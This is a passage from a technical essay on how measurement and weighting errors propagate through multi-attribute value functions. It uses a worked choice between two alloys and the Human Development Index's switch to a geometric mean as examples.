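To choose, the engineer needs the error in the difference between the two values. If P's errors are independent of Q's, the variances add again, even though the values are subtracted, because an error in Q's value is as likely to widen the gap as to narrow it:

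$$s_d^2 = s_P^2 + s_Q^2 = 2 \times 0.003125 = 0.00625.$$

The standard deviation $s_d$ is 0.079, about eight times P's lead.

Suppose also that the errors are normal and that the engineer had no prior information, in the sense that every true difference seemed equally plausible before the tests. After the tests, the true difference then has a normal distribution centred on the observed one, and

$$\Pr(v_P > v_Q) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat v_P - \hat v_Q}{s_d}\right),$$

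where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a normal quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $z$. Here it is $\Phi(0.01/0.079)$, or about 0.55. The readings favour P only slightly more than a coin toss would.

The next table changes one thing at a time.

| Case | P's lead | Standard deviation of its error | Probability that P is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 0.010 | 0.079 | 0.55 |
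| Larger lead | 0.050 | 0.079 | 0.74 |
| Larger still | 0.130 | 0.079 | 0.95 |
| Error in strength halved | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.58 |
| All errors halved | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.60 |
| Weight of strength 0.4 | −0.044 | 0.071 | 0.27 |
| Weight of strength 0.6 | 0.064 | 0.089 | 0.76 |

Better instruments help surprisingly little when the lead is this small. If the lead stayed at 0.01, the errors would have to be 13 times smaller for the engineer to be 95% sure of P, which means averaging about 170 independent repetitions of every test. (The lead would probably not stay at 0.01, of course. New readings would move it, and that is the main reason to take them.)

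The weights have a much larger effect because they change the lead as well as its error. Giving strength more weight makes the comparison noisier, since strength is the badly measured attribute, but P's lead grows faster than the noise. If an engineer cannot decide between weights of 0.4 and 0.6 for strength, that uncertainty therefore matters more than the measurement error.

Lam's Purdue University dissertation, *Multi-criteria decision-making with random parameters*, suggests that no further modelling is needed if the gap between two alternatives is large enough to outweigh such variances. With these alloys, a lead of 0.13 would probably be large enough, but the actual lead is much smaller.

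Both assumptions behind the 0.55 are questionable. The variance formula works for errors with distributions of any shape, but using $\Phi$ requires the error in the difference to be roughly normal. A sum of many independent errors of similar size is usually close to normal, whatever the shape of each error's distribution, but a sum over two attributes may not be. With the whole-number errors that Herrmann and Mehta use, an analyst would instead have to add up the probabilities of the possible combinations of errors. The assumption of no prior information is false here because the engineer knows how alloys of this kind vary, and using that knowledge changes the probability.

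### Errors that both alloys share

So far P's errors have been independent of Q's. To allow for a badly calibrated strength machine, the model needs another term. For attribute $j$ of alternative $i$,

$$\text{reading} = \mu_{ij} + b_j + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $b_j$ is an unknown offset that is the same for every alternative and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is now only the independent part of the error. The difference between the plug-in values is

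$$\hat v_P - \hat v_Q = (v_P - v_Q) + \sum_j w_j(\varepsilon_{Pj} - \varepsilon_{Qj}).$$

The offset adds $w_j b_j$ to each overall value, so it cancels when we subtract one value from the other. The independent errors remain because P's errors differ from Q's.

Cox and van der Veen, in *Examples of evaluating measurement uncertainty*, use the same structure to explain where correlation comes from. If two results each contain one common error and one error of their own, their covariance equals the variance of the common error. The general formula for a comparison is therefore

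$$s_d^2 = s_P^2 + s_Q^2 - 2\,\mathrm{cov}(P,Q),$$

where $\mathrm{cov}(P,Q)$ is the covariance of the errors in the two overall values.

Suppose that the strength error of 0.10 consists of a calibration offset shared by both alloys, with a standard deviation of 0.08, and an independent part with a standard deviation of 0.06 (the squares add up, since 0.0064 + 0.0036 = 0.01). Each alloy's overall value is as uncertain as before, at 0.056, but the standard deviation of the difference falls from 0.079 to 0.055 because the shared offset cancels. The probability that P is better rises only from 0.55 to 0.57 with the actual lead of 0.01, but it would rise from 0.90 to 0.96 with a lead of 0.10.

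Recalibrating the machine perfectly would reduce the error in each alloy's value from 0.056 to 0.039 but would not change the error in the comparison. The calibration is therefore worth paying for if an engineer wants to know how good P is, but not if the engineer only wants to know whether P is better than Q.

However, the offsets do not cancel if one laboratory tests P and another tests Q, because each laboratory has its own. The offset also remains if the engineer compares P's measured strength with a handbook figure for the grey cast iron it is meant to replace. To cancel, the offset must also be a constant amount. A machine that reads 5% high overstates the difference between the alloys by 5%, so the measured strength gap of 0.28 would really be 0.267, and about 0.007 of P's 0.01 lead would come from the machine. Even a constant offset generally does not cancel when the single-attribute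 functions are curved.

Herrmann and Mehta assume that the decision-maker's beliefs about different alternatives are independent, though they note that their approach could be extended. This assumption suits errors that vary from one test to the next but leaves out offsets shared between alternatives. With a weighted sum, leaving out these offsets makes comparisons between alternatives look less certain than they are.

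Cox and van der Veen point out that leaving out a covariance amounts to setting it to zero, which also needs a justification. When a laboratory doesn't supply the covariance, they consider it reasonable to guess the correlation, because it must lie between −1 and 1 and one can often work out its sign. JCGM offers a cleaner method, treating the shared influence as a separate input with its own uncertainty. The term $b_j$ is such an input.

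### When more attributes average the errors out

Errors shared between *attributes* behave quite differently. Suppose a value function has $k$ attributes with equal weights of $1/k$, each with an error of standard deviation $s$, and any two errors on the same alternative have correlation $r$. The variance formula then becomes

$$s_v^2 = s^2\,\frac{1 + (k-1)r}{k}.$$

With independent errors this is $s^2/k$, so the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of attributes. With a positive correlation it never falls below $s\sqrt{r}$, however many attributes there are. For $s = 0.10$:

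| Number of attributes | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.081 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.066 |
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.061 |
| 50 | 0.014 | 0.056 |

With a correlation of 0.3, the forty attributes after the tenth achieve almost nothing.

In an extreme case from JCGM, ten resistors of 1,000 ohms each are calibrated against a single standard with an uncertainty of 0.1 ohm. Someone who connects them in series and treats the ten errors as independent gets an uncertainty of 0.32 ohms for the total resistance. The correct figure is 1 ohm, because an error in the standard shifts all ten calibrated values by the same amount in the same direction.

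Partly shared errors are more common. Cox and van der Veen describe a laboratory that averages two thermometers, each with an uncertainty of about 0.0032 kelvin. If their errors were independent, the average would have an uncertainty of 0.0023 kelvin. But both thermometers were calibrated against the same reference thermometer and sit in the same bath, whose temperature is slightly uneven, so the uncertainty of the average is 0.0029 kelvin, only a little less than that of one thermometer.

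Unequal weights also limit how much errors average out. If one of ten attributes has a weight of 0.55 and the other nine have 0.05 each, the squared weights add up to 0.325. Independent errors of equal size then average out only about as well as they would over three equally weighted attributes.

This averaging interests researchers who study judgement because it bears on whether people should score attributes separately or judge each alternative as a whole. Ravinder and Kleinmuntz (1991), in *Random Error in Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility*, worked out conditions under which separate scores give a more consistent result than a single overall judgement. *Decomposition, interdependence and precision in multiattribute utility measurements* (1997) found that the variance of an additive utility falls rapidly as the number of attributes grows, but that splitting the judgement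 into more than about ten attributes is relatively ineffective. That analysis also treated the weights as uncertain, so its numbers do not apply directly to instrument readings, but the pattern matches the table.

For the alloys, strength is probably the most useful attribute to split. If the engineer replaces the single strength reading with two independent ones, each with an error of 0.10 and half of strength's weight, strength's contribution to the variance halves and the standard deviation of each overall value falls from 0.056 to 0.043. The gain is smaller if both readings come from the same porous test part, because they then share much of their error. The error from the pores in P's part does not cancel when P and Q are compared, as a calibration offset would, because Q's part has different pores. Giving each reading the full weight of 0.5 would be a worse mistake, since strength would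 then count double.

### The reliability of the overall value

Averaging over more attributes can shrink the true differences between alternatives as well as the error. For example, an alloy's excellent strength has little effect on its average score when its nine other properties are mediocre. A value function should therefore be judged by the size of its errors relative to the true differences, not by its errors alone.

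Psychologists measure this with *reliability*, the share of the variance in a set of scores that comes from true differences rather than error. For strength, true differences among alloys have a variance of 0.15² = 0.0225 and errors have a variance of 0.01, so the reliability is 0.0225/0.0325, or 0.69. For elongation it is 0.0225/0.025 = 0.90.

Mosier (1943), in *On the Reliability of a Weighted Composite*, derived the reliability of a weighted sum of test scores. His formula applies equally well to alloys. Let $S_j$ be the standard deviation of the readings on attribute $j$ across alternatives, $\rho_j$ their reliability and $r_{j\ell}$ the correlation between readings on two attributes. If the errors are uncorrelated, the reliability of the overall value is

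$$R = 1 - \frac{\sum_j w_j^2 S_j^2 (1-\rho_j)}{\sum_j w_j^2 S_j^2 + 2\sum_{j<\ell} w_j w_\ell\, r_{j\ell} S_j S_\ell}.$$

The numerator is the error variance $\sum w_j^2 s_j^2$ in another notation, and the denominator is the total variance of the plug-in values. Strength and elongation are uncorrelated among alloys of this kind, so

$$R = 1 - \frac{0.003125}{0.25 \times 0.0325 + 0.25 \times 0.025} = 1 - \frac{0.003125}{0.014375} = 0.78.$$

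This lies between the reliabilities of the two attributes. Mosier showed that it must, because when attributes are uncorrelated, the reliability of their weighted sum is a weighted mean of their reliabilities, with weights $w_j^2 S_j^2$. Ten unrelated attributes with a reliability of 0.69 each therefore produce an overall value with a reliability of 0.69. The error shrinks by a factor of about three, but so do the true differences between the alloys. Mosier complained that his colleagues overlooked this and engaged in "the uncritical combination of unrelated measures."

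Several readings of the *same* property work better, because the true differences survive the averaging. For $n$ equally reliable and equally weighted measures of one thing, Mosier's formula reduces to an older result, the Spearman–Brown formula:

$$R = \frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

Two independent strength tests raise the reliability of strength from 0.69 to 0.82, and that of the overall value from 0.78 to 0.86.

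Properties that are merely related fall in between. *Composite Scores*, a chapter of an online psychometrics textbook, gives an example of three test scores with reliabilities of 0.88, 0.80 and 0.76 and correlations between 0.5 and 0.7. Their unweighted sum has a reliability of 0.92, higher than any of the three. If the scores were uncorrelated, the sum's reliability would be only 0.81.

Mosier's correlations describe how the attributes vary from one alternative to another. If strong alloys also tend to stretch well, good alloys are good on both attributes and stand out more clearly from the noise. The 1997 study of decomposition advised making every effort to avoid positive correlations between single-attribute utilities, but it dealt with the uncertainty in one alternative's utility, which positive correlations increase.

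A shortlist usually has the opposite pattern. Removing every alloy that another beats on both attributes leaves alloys that trade strength for elongation, as P and Q do. If the true magnitudes on such a list had a correlation of −0.5, with the same spread as before, the reliability of the overall value would drop from 0.78 to 0.64, because the alloys would differ less in true overall value while the measurement error stayed the same.

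Mosier also derived the weights that maximize a sum's reliability. A component should get more weight the more it correlates with the others and the less error variance it has. He thought this a legitimate way to choose weights when testers had no measurable criterion to aim at. A decision-maker, however, can aim at their own preferences. If the attributes are uncorrelated, the most reliable sum puts all the weight on the best-measured one. The engineer would then choose by elongation alone, with a reliability of 0.90. Q would win easily, but the scale would ignore half of what the engineer cares about.

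A reliability of 0.78 is compatible with near-total doubt about which of P and Q has the higher value. If the magnitudes and errors are both normally distributed, the plug-in values put two randomly chosen alloys in the right order about 85% of the time. The true values of two such alloys typically differ by 0.15 (the standard deviation of the difference), and the errors are small enough that most gaps of that size can still be detected. P and Q differ by only 0.01 in their readings, so the plug-in values are of little help in ordering them.

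## How nonlinear value functions change the errors and the ranking

With a weighted sum, an error of 0.1 in strength changes any alloy's overall value by 0.05. With a nonlinear function, the effect depends on the alloy's attribute levels, and the choice of function can reverse the ranking even without errors.

### Four functions, one set of readings

The table applies four functions to the engineer's readings, which are 0.90 and 0.40 for P and 0.62 and 0.66 for Q.

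| Function | Formula | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 0.650 | 0.640 |
| Geometric mean | $\sqrt{x_1 x_2}$ | 0.600 | 0.640 |
| Quadratic mean | $\sqrt{(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2}$ | 0.696 | 0.640 |
| Minimum | the lower of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.400 | 0.620 |

When an alloy's two scores are equal, all four functions give it that same score as its value. Q's scores are nearly equal, so its value hardly changes between functions. P's scores are very uneven, and its value ranges from 0.40 to 0.70.

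Let $m$ be the average of the two scores and $d$ half the distance between them, so that $d$ measures how uneven they are. The weighted sum is $m$, the geometric mean is $\sqrt{m^2 - d^2}$, the quadratic mean is $\sqrt{m^2 + d^2}$ and the minimum is $m - d$. For a given $m$, the geometric mean and the minimum fall as $d$ grows, while the quadratic mean rises. P has $m = 0.65$ and $d = 0.25$, and Q has $m = 0.64$ and $d = 0.02$, so P is just ahead on the weighted sum.

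Which function is right depends on the engineer's preferences. The minimum suits a part that fails as soon as its weakest property gives out. The quadratic mean suits someone who would rather have one outstanding property than two decent ones, perhaps because the design can work around the weakness. Under the geometric mean, strength can make up for poor elongation, but it takes more and more strength to do so as elongation gets worse. (The multiplicative form with a positive product term also put Q first, for much the same reason.)

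These functions all belong to one family, the *generalized means*:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{x_1^p + x_2^p}{2}\right)^{1/p}.$$

Setting $p = 1$ gives the weighted sum, and $p = 2$ gives the quadratic mean. The geometric mean is the limit as $p$ approaches 0, and the minimum is the limit as $p$ goes to minus infinity. *Inequality Adjustment Criteria for the Human Development Index* (2010) discusses replacing a weighted average with such means when an index should penalize unevenness. P and Q tie at a $p$ of about 0.8, close to the weighted sum's value of 1. An engineer with even a mild dislike of uneven alloys should therefore prefer Q, if the readings are correct.

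The geometric mean needs a meaningful zero, because a score of 0 on one attribute makes the whole value 0. On the rescaled elongation scale, where P scores 0.30 and Q scores 0.82, Q's lead grows from 0.04 to 0.19. Adjusting the weights undid this rescaling for the weighted sum, but it cannot do so in general for the geometric mean, because moving the zero changes the trade-offs between attributes.

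### The effect of small errors

If the errors are small, the value function is nearly straight over the range they cover. The plug-in value is then approximately

$$v(\mu + \varepsilon) \approx v(\mu) + \sum_j \frac{\partial v}{\partial x_j}\,\varepsilon_j,$$

where the partial derivative $\partial v/\partial x_j$ is the slope of the overall value with respect to attribute $j$. The error is again a weighted sum of the errors in the readings, with slopes in place of weights. For independent errors, its variance is

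$$s_v^2 \approx \sum_j \left(\frac{\partial v}{\partial x_j}\right)^2 s_j^2.$$

This is *first-order propagation*, and the slopes are the sensitivity coefficients in JCGM's law. The engineer should evaluate them at the true magnitudes but doesn't know those, and so has to use the readings.

For the geometric mean the slope is $v/(2x_j)$, so it is steep where a score is low and gentle where it is high.

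| | Slope for strength | Slope for elongation | Standard deviation of the error in $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.050 |
| Q | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.057 |

Under the geometric mean, an elongation error of 0.05 changes P's value by about 0.038 but Q's by only 0.024, because elongation is P's weak point. Elongation error accounts for 56% of P's error variance, compared with 20% under the weighted sum, even though the engineer measures elongation twice as precisely as strength.

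Q leads by 0.040, and the error in the difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.050^2 + 0.057^2} = 0.076$. If the errors are normal and the engineer has no prior information, Q is truly better with probability $\Phi(0.040/0.076)$, or about 0.70. Under the quadratic mean, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.74 that P is truly better.

A nonlinear value function also changes the effect of errors shared by all alternatives. Suppose the elongation machine adds 0.05 to every reading. Under the weighted sum, this offset cancels when the engineer compares the alloys. Under the geometric mean, P's value rises from 0.600 to 0.636 and Q's from 0.640 to 0.663, so the gap shrinks from 0.040 to 0.027. P gains more because its value rises more steeply with elongation.

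Proportional errors have the opposite effect. A machine that reads 5% high on elongation multiplies both geometric means by $\sqrt{1.05}$, which leaves their order and ratio unchanged, but the same error distorts the comparison under the weighted sum. To tell whether a calibration error is harmless, an engineer therefore has to know both the kind of error and how the value function combines the attributes.

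### Curvature and the average

First-order propagation treats the errors as if they averaged out. With a curved function they don't quite. For one attribute, adding the next term of the expansion gives

$$v(\mu + \varepsilon) \approx v(\mu) + v'(\mu)\,\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2} v''(\mu)\,\varepsilon^2.$$

Now average over many errors. The middle term vanishes because the errors have mean zero. The average of $\varepsilon^2$ is the variance $s^2$, so the last term becomes

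$$\tfrac{1}{2} v''(\mu)\, s^2.$$

The second derivative $v''$ measures curvature. It is negative for a *concave* function, whose slope falls as the level rises, so a downward error lowers the value more than an equal upward error raises it. It is positive for a *convex* function, whose slope rises. With several attributes and independent errors, each attribute contributes its own second-derivative term, and the terms add up. If the errors are correlated, each pair of attributes adds a further term, equal to the covariance of their errors times the mixed second derivative.

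Under the geometric mean, the total is −0.0021 for P and −0.0025 for Q. Both are far smaller than errors of 0.05 or more, and they change the gap between the alloys by only 0.0004. Under the quadratic mean, which is convex, P's term is +0.0013. The four functions therefore disagree about these alloys because they treat uneven profiles differently, and how they average errors contributes very little.

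Curvature matters more for a poor score measured badly. Under the geometric mean, the term for one attribute is a fraction $s_j^2/(8x_j^2)$ of the overall value. With an elongation error of 0.05, that is 0.2% at P's elongation of 0.40, but 3% at 0.10. At 0.05 it would be 12.5%, though by then the error is as large as the score and the expansion is no longer reliable. (How well the second-order approximation performs across realistic decisions is a separate, empirical question.)

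### Why two corrections point in opposite directions

An analyst who knows about curvature may still correct the plug-in value in the wrong direction, because two different averages involve the same term.

Suppose one attribute has the concave value function $v(x) = \sqrt{x}$, and its measurement error is +0.24 or −0.24 with equal probability. An alloy with a true magnitude of 0.25 has a true value of 0.5. Its reading will be either 0.49 or 0.01, which gives a plug-in value of 0.7 or 0.1. Over many repeated measurements, the plug-in value averages 0.4, which is lower than the true value.

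Now suppose the engineer has one reading of 0.25 and considers the magnitudes 0.49 and 0.01 equally likely. The plug-in value is 0.5. The possible true values are 0.7 and 0.1, which average 0.4, so the plug-in value is higher than the expected true value.

In symbols, with $w$ for the reading,

$$E[v(w) \mid \mu] \approx v(\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}v''s^2, \qquad E[v(\mu) \mid w] \approx v(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}v''s^2.$$

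The first average holds the magnitude fixed and lets the reading vary. A laboratory that wants its estimates to be right on average over repeated tests must therefore subtract the curvature term, which raises the estimate because the term is negative. The second average holds the reading fixed and lets the magnitude vary, so an engineer who wants an alloy's expected value given its test result must add the term, which lowers the estimate. For P under the geometric mean, the laboratory would report about 0.602 and the engineer would use about 0.598.

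The engineer has one set of readings and must choose between alloys whose magnitudes are unknown, so the second average is the relevant one. If the engineer applied the laboratory's correction and then chose the alloy with the highest estimate, the choice would favour alloys with large errors, because the correction grows with the error variance.

The two formulas cannot both hold for every alloy in a real population, because the first implies that plug-in values are too low on average across the population and the second implies that they are too high. The second formula fails because it assumes a belief centred on the reading. Readings in a population are more spread out than magnitudes, so a very high reading probably overstates the magnitude and a very low one probably understates it. An engineer who knows how alloys of this kind vary should move the centre of the belief from the reading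 towards the population average. For extreme readings, that adjustment can easily exceed the one for curvature.

### Kinks and thresholds

The expansion requires a smooth function. The minimum has a *kink* where the two scores are equal, and Q is close to it.

At Q's readings, strength is the lower score, but there is a 36% chance that Q's elongation is really lower than its strength. First-order propagation ignores this chance and wrongly gives the error in Q's value a standard deviation of 0.10, because the slope at the readings is 1 for strength and 0 for elongation. The second derivatives there are zero, which wrongly suggests that no correction for curvature is needed. If the engineer's beliefs about the magnitudes are normal and centred on the readings, the true minimum has a mean of 0.593 and a standard deviation of 0.074. The mean is 0.027 below the plug-in value of 0.62, a correction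 about ten times as large as under the geometric mean.

P is far from its kink, since its elongation is almost certainly lower than its strength. Its minimum has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.05, as the expansion predicts. The probability that Q is better under the minimum is about 0.98. So the probability that P is better ranges from 0.02 to 0.74, depending on the function. The engineer should therefore choose a function before paying for more tests.

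A *threshold* is worse than a kink because the value jumps. Suppose an alloy with an elongation below 0.38 is worthless for the motor part, and the engineer scores any other alloy by the weighted sum. Both readings pass, so P still scores higher than Q, 0.65 to 0.64. But P's reading is only 0.02 above the threshold, and with an error of 0.05 there is a 34% chance that its true elongation is below it. P's expected value is therefore about 0.44, while Q's is still 0.64.

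First-order propagation misses the jump at a threshold because it uses only the local slopes, which on either side are those of an ordinary weighted sum. Simulation is safer for such functions. The analyst draws many plausible sets of magnitudes, calculates the value for each and averages the results.

### Transformations that keep the ranking but not the averages

Taking the logarithm of a value function, as Smith and Dyer did, doesn't change the ranking of alternatives whose attribute levels are known. But when the levels are uncertain, two functions that rank known alternatives identically can recommend different choices.

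For example, suppose one alloy has an overall value of 0.60 for certain, and another has an even chance of 0.36 or 0.90. The average for the second alloy is 0.63, so it wins. In logarithms, the sure alloy scores $\ln 0.60 = -0.511$. The other averages

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln 0.36 + \ln 0.90) = -0.564,$$

so it loses. The logarithm stretches differences between low values and compresses differences between high ones, so the chance of 0.36 counts for more.

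This can easily happen with the geometric mean, since many analysts would use its logarithm, $0.5 \ln x_1 + 0.5 \ln x_2$, instead. If one analyst used the geometric mean and another used the logarithm, they could agree completely about the engineer's preferences between known alloys but disagree about which uncertain alloy has the higher expected value.

The probability of being best does not have this problem. An increasing transformation, such as the logarithm, preserves the order of the true values, so it leaves this probability unchanged. For P and Q, repeating the first-order calculation in logarithms again gives Q a 0.70 probability of being best.

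To choose by expected value, the engineer must specify which scale to average on, and preferences between known alloys don't determine that scale. Herrmann and Mehta specify it with a utility function $U(v)$, and they simulated both risk-neutral and risk-averse decision-makers. If an analyst replaces $v$ with its logarithm, the recommendation stays the same as long as the analyst also changes $U$ to undo the logarithm. An analyst who changes $v$ but not $U$ changes the attitude to risk attributed to the engineer, perhaps without noticing.

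### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index (HDI) scores countries on health, education and income. In 2010, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) switched it from an arithmetic to a geometric mean. Economists have studied the errors in its data. The index produces a ranking rather than a choice, but governments, companies and charities have used it in deciding where money goes.

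UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) explain how the HDI is calculated. Life expectancy scores 0 at 20 years and 1 at 85. The education score is the average of a score for the schooling adults have had and a score for the schooling children can expect. The income score uses the logarithm of income per person, so each extra dollar adds less, and goes from 0 at $100 to 1 at $75,000. The HDI is the cube root of the product of the three scores. In the notes' example, Benin scores 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income, which gives an HDI of 0.515. The arithmetic mean of the three scores is 0.525.

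*Improving the Measurement of Human Development*, a research paper for UNDP by Herrero, Martínez and Villar (2010), proposed using the geometric mean in the Human Development Index (HDI). The old index treated its three dimensions as perfect substitutes, so the same gain in income could always offset a given loss of health. *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, published by New York University's Development Research Institute, defended the change on the ground that people gain more from an improvement in something they have little of.

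VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* points out that when UNDP adopted the geometric mean in 2010, it also changed the income and education measures and the bounds of the scales, so comparing published scores mixes the effects of these changes. NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) isolated the effect of the geometric mean by holding the data constant, and found that it considerably lowered the scores of many countries in sub-Saharan Africa. Its author nevertheless agreed that perfect substitutability had been a dubious feature of the old formula. Ravallion, in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, objected that the new formula also greatly reduced the weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones.

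The slopes illustrate Ravallion's objection. Under the arithmetic mean, each dimension has a slope of 1/3. Under the geometric mean, the slope is the HDI divided by three times the dimension's score. For Benin this is 0.27 for health, 0.43 for education and 0.31 for income. Another year of life expectancy adds 0.0042 to Benin's index, compared with 0.0051 under the arithmetic mean. The defenders replied that UNDP should judge a formula by its principles, not by which countries it makes look bad. That is a fair response to complaints about low scores, but it doesn't answer Ravallion, because how much a year of life should count in a poor country is itself a question of principle.

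The change from an arithmetic to a geometric mean matters most for countries whose scores are uneven. In UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025), Brunei and Kazakhstan tie at 0.837. Kazakhstan's three scores are all between 0.80 and 0.87, whereas Brunei has the maximum score for income and only about 0.69 for education. With an arithmetic mean, Brunei would lead by roughly 0.01, in a part of the table where neighbouring countries often differ by 0.001 to 0.003.

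Brunei is also next to a kink. Its income of $75,827 per person is just above the $75,000 ceiling, beyond which extra income adds nothing. If the true figure were $5,000 higher, Brunei's HDI would not change, but if the figure were $5,000 lower, the HDI would fall by about 0.002.

### How large the errors in the index are

*Classification, Detection and Consequences of Data Error* (Wolff, Chong and Auffhammer, 2011) estimated the errors in the HDI for 99 countries between 1990 and 2006, when the index was still an arithmetic mean. It measured error using the revisions that national statistics offices and international agencies regularly make to their figures. For each year, it compared the published index with the index recalculated by the same formula from the data as revised by 2006.

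The standard deviation of the difference averaged 0.026 across countries, ranging from 0.004 for the United States to 0.069 for Syria. It tended to be larger in less developed countries. Revisions can also reverse rankings decades later. In 2000, UNDP scored Portugal at 0.73 for 1975, below Venezuela. By 2006, it had revised Portugal's 1975 score to 0.79, well above Venezuela's.

The errors in the three dimensions were nearly uncorrelated, so they partly cancelled in the average. For the years from 1999, the formula for independent errors predicted a standard deviation of 0.014 in the overall index, and the observed value was 0.015. This is good evidence that simple error propagation works on real data when the function is a plain average. However, these estimates probably understate the total error, because they treat the revised data as true and so miss any error that the revisions did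 not correct.

Wolff and colleagues also found that a country's rank would shift by nine places on average in simulations, with a 95% range of about 20 places either way. UNDP's earlier changes to the formula accounted for 86% of the variance behind these shifts, and data revisions accounted for the other 14%. The simulation gave each country a separate random error, but a new formula tends to move similar countries together. Morocco and Egypt, for instance, had scores of 0.49 and 0.50 under the 1990 formula, and a later formula would have given them 0.54 and 0.56. These shared shifts largely cancel between countries close in rank, so nine places is probably too many.

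By a rough estimate from these error sizes, the geometric mean also made Benin's HDI more sensitive to errors in its schooling data without making it much noisier overall. In the less industrialized countries, the typical revision was about 0.03 for health and education and 0.02 for income. With errors of that size, the standard deviation of Benin's HDI would rise from 0.016 under the arithmetic mean to 0.017 under the geometric mean, and education's share of the error variance would rise from 41% to 61%. The curvature term would lower the average by only about 0.0005.

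Small errors have larger consequences when users turn the index into categories. At the time of the study, UNDP called countries below 0.5 "low" and those at 0.8 or above "high". Based on data revisions alone, Brazil, at 0.792, had a 37% chance of belonging in the high category, and about 10 of the 99 countries were probably in the wrong category. The pharmaceutical company Merck used the categories to set discounts, offering up to 90% to countries in the low category and 75% to those in the medium one.

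Wolff and colleagues recommended abolishing the categories, but UNDP kept them and since 2014 has used fixed boundaries at 0.550, 0.700 and 0.800. Makhana Mornings' *India's Human Development Index hits 0.700, rank unchanged* (2026) reports that India's index rose from 0.699 in 2024 to 0.700 in 2025, moving the country from medium to high development while its rank stayed at 127th. If revisions are still about as large as they were before 2006, India's true index is nearly as likely to be below 0.700 as above it. The direction of the change may be more reliable than the category, because an error that persists from one year to the next mostly cancels when the two years are compared.

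## Errors in judged weights and ratings

The engineer's weights, treated as exact so far, are judgements, and the engineer might well give different ones if asked the same questions again next month. Ratings are often judgements too. For example, no instrument measures how pleasant an office is, so a person has to rate it.

### An error that every alternative shares

If strength has weight $w$ and elongation has weight $1 - w$, P's lead over Q is

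$$0.28w - 0.26(1 - w) = 0.54w - 0.26.$$

The lead is 0.01 when $w$ is 0.5 and disappears when $w$ falls to about 0.48. So if the engineer has overstated the weight of strength by just 0.02, P has no real lead, even if all four readings are perfect. (The true weight here is the one the engineer would settle on after enough thought.)

An error in a reading affects only one alloy, but an error in a weight affects the overall value of every alloy, because the engineer uses the same weights for all of them. If strength has too much weight, every strong alloy scores too high.

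To work out the effect on a comparison, write $x_P$ and $x_Q$ for the two alloys' lists of scores and $\Sigma$ for the *covariance matrix* of the weights. This is a square table with the variance of each weight on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of weights elsewhere. The variance of P's lead is then

$$(x_P - x_Q)^{\mathsf T}\, \Sigma\, (x_P - x_Q) = \sum_j \sum_\ell (x_{Pj} - x_{Qj})(x_{P\ell} - x_{Q\ell})\,\Sigma_{j\ell}.$$

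When two weights add up to 1, any error in one is an equal and opposite error in the other. If each weight's error has a standard deviation of 0.05, P's lead has a standard deviation of 0.54 × 0.05 = 0.027. If the attributes were measured without error and the weight error were normal, P would be better with probability $\Phi(0.01/0.027)$, or about 0.64. Adding the measurement errors brings the probability back to 0.55, and the weight error then contributes only about a tenth of the variance in P's lead.

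Only the differences between the alloys appear in the formula, so the weight of an attribute on which they score the same does not affect which one is chosen. Suppose a third alloy, R, scores 0.85 and 0.35. P scores 0.05 higher on both attributes, and therefore 0.05 higher overall whatever the weights are. Errors in the weights cannot put R ahead of P, but measurement errors of the usual size leave a 26% chance that R is really better.

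Train's *Simulation Methods for Probit and Related Models Based on Convenient Error Partitioning* describes the same structure in models of consumer choice, where random parameters common to all the options make their utilities covary. Errors in judged ratings differ because a rating that is too high for one office affects only that office. If a judge is equally strict with every office, the error cancels when the offices' weighted sums are compared, as a calibration offset does.

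### Jessop's model of imprecise weights

The formula requires a covariance matrix, but few people can state a covariance. Jessop (2011), in *Using imprecise estimates for weights*, asks only for a low, a central and a high estimate of each weight. If the low and high estimates $l$ and $h$ bound a 90% interval, the standard deviation is roughly $s = (h - l)/3.25$. For example, if an engineer's low and high estimates for the weight of strength are 0.42 and 0.58, the standard deviation of that weight is about 0.05.

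Jessop then fits a *Dirichlet distribution*, which is a probability distribution over sets of positive numbers that add up to 1. It needs the average weights $e_j$ and one more number, $\nu$, for their overall precision:

$$\mathrm{var}(w_j) = \frac{e_j(1 - e_j)}{\nu + 1}, \qquad \mathrm{cov}(w_j, w_\ell) = -\frac{e_j e_\ell}{\nu + 1}.$$

The covariances are negative because a larger weight on one attribute leaves less for the others. Jessop calculates a precision, $e_j(1 - e_j)/s_j^2 - 1$, from each stated range and takes the average as $\nu$. For the engineer, $\nu$ is 0.25/0.0025 − 1 = 99.

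Using a single precision for all the weights is convenient but crude. Jessop asked a business school graduate to weight nine attributes of MBA programmes, such as the salary increase and the share of women on the faculty. Her least precise weight was for women faculty, with a standard deviation of 0.025. In the fitted distribution it was 0.013, about half the uncertainty she had expressed.

There is a more serious problem in what Jessop did next. To decide whether two programmes' scores differ by more than the uncertain weights could explain, he divided the difference by

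$$\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(y_k) + \mathrm{var}(y_l)},$$

where $y_k$ and $y_l$ are the overall values of the two programmes. He called the difference significant at the 5% level if the result was at least 1.96. This formula leaves out the covariance between the two values, although both come from the same weights. The alloys show how much that matters, again with a standard deviation of 0.05 for each weight.

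| Comparison | Lead | Standard deviation, full formula | Standard deviation, covariance left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| P over Q | 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.025 |
| P over R | 0.05 | 0 | 0.035 |

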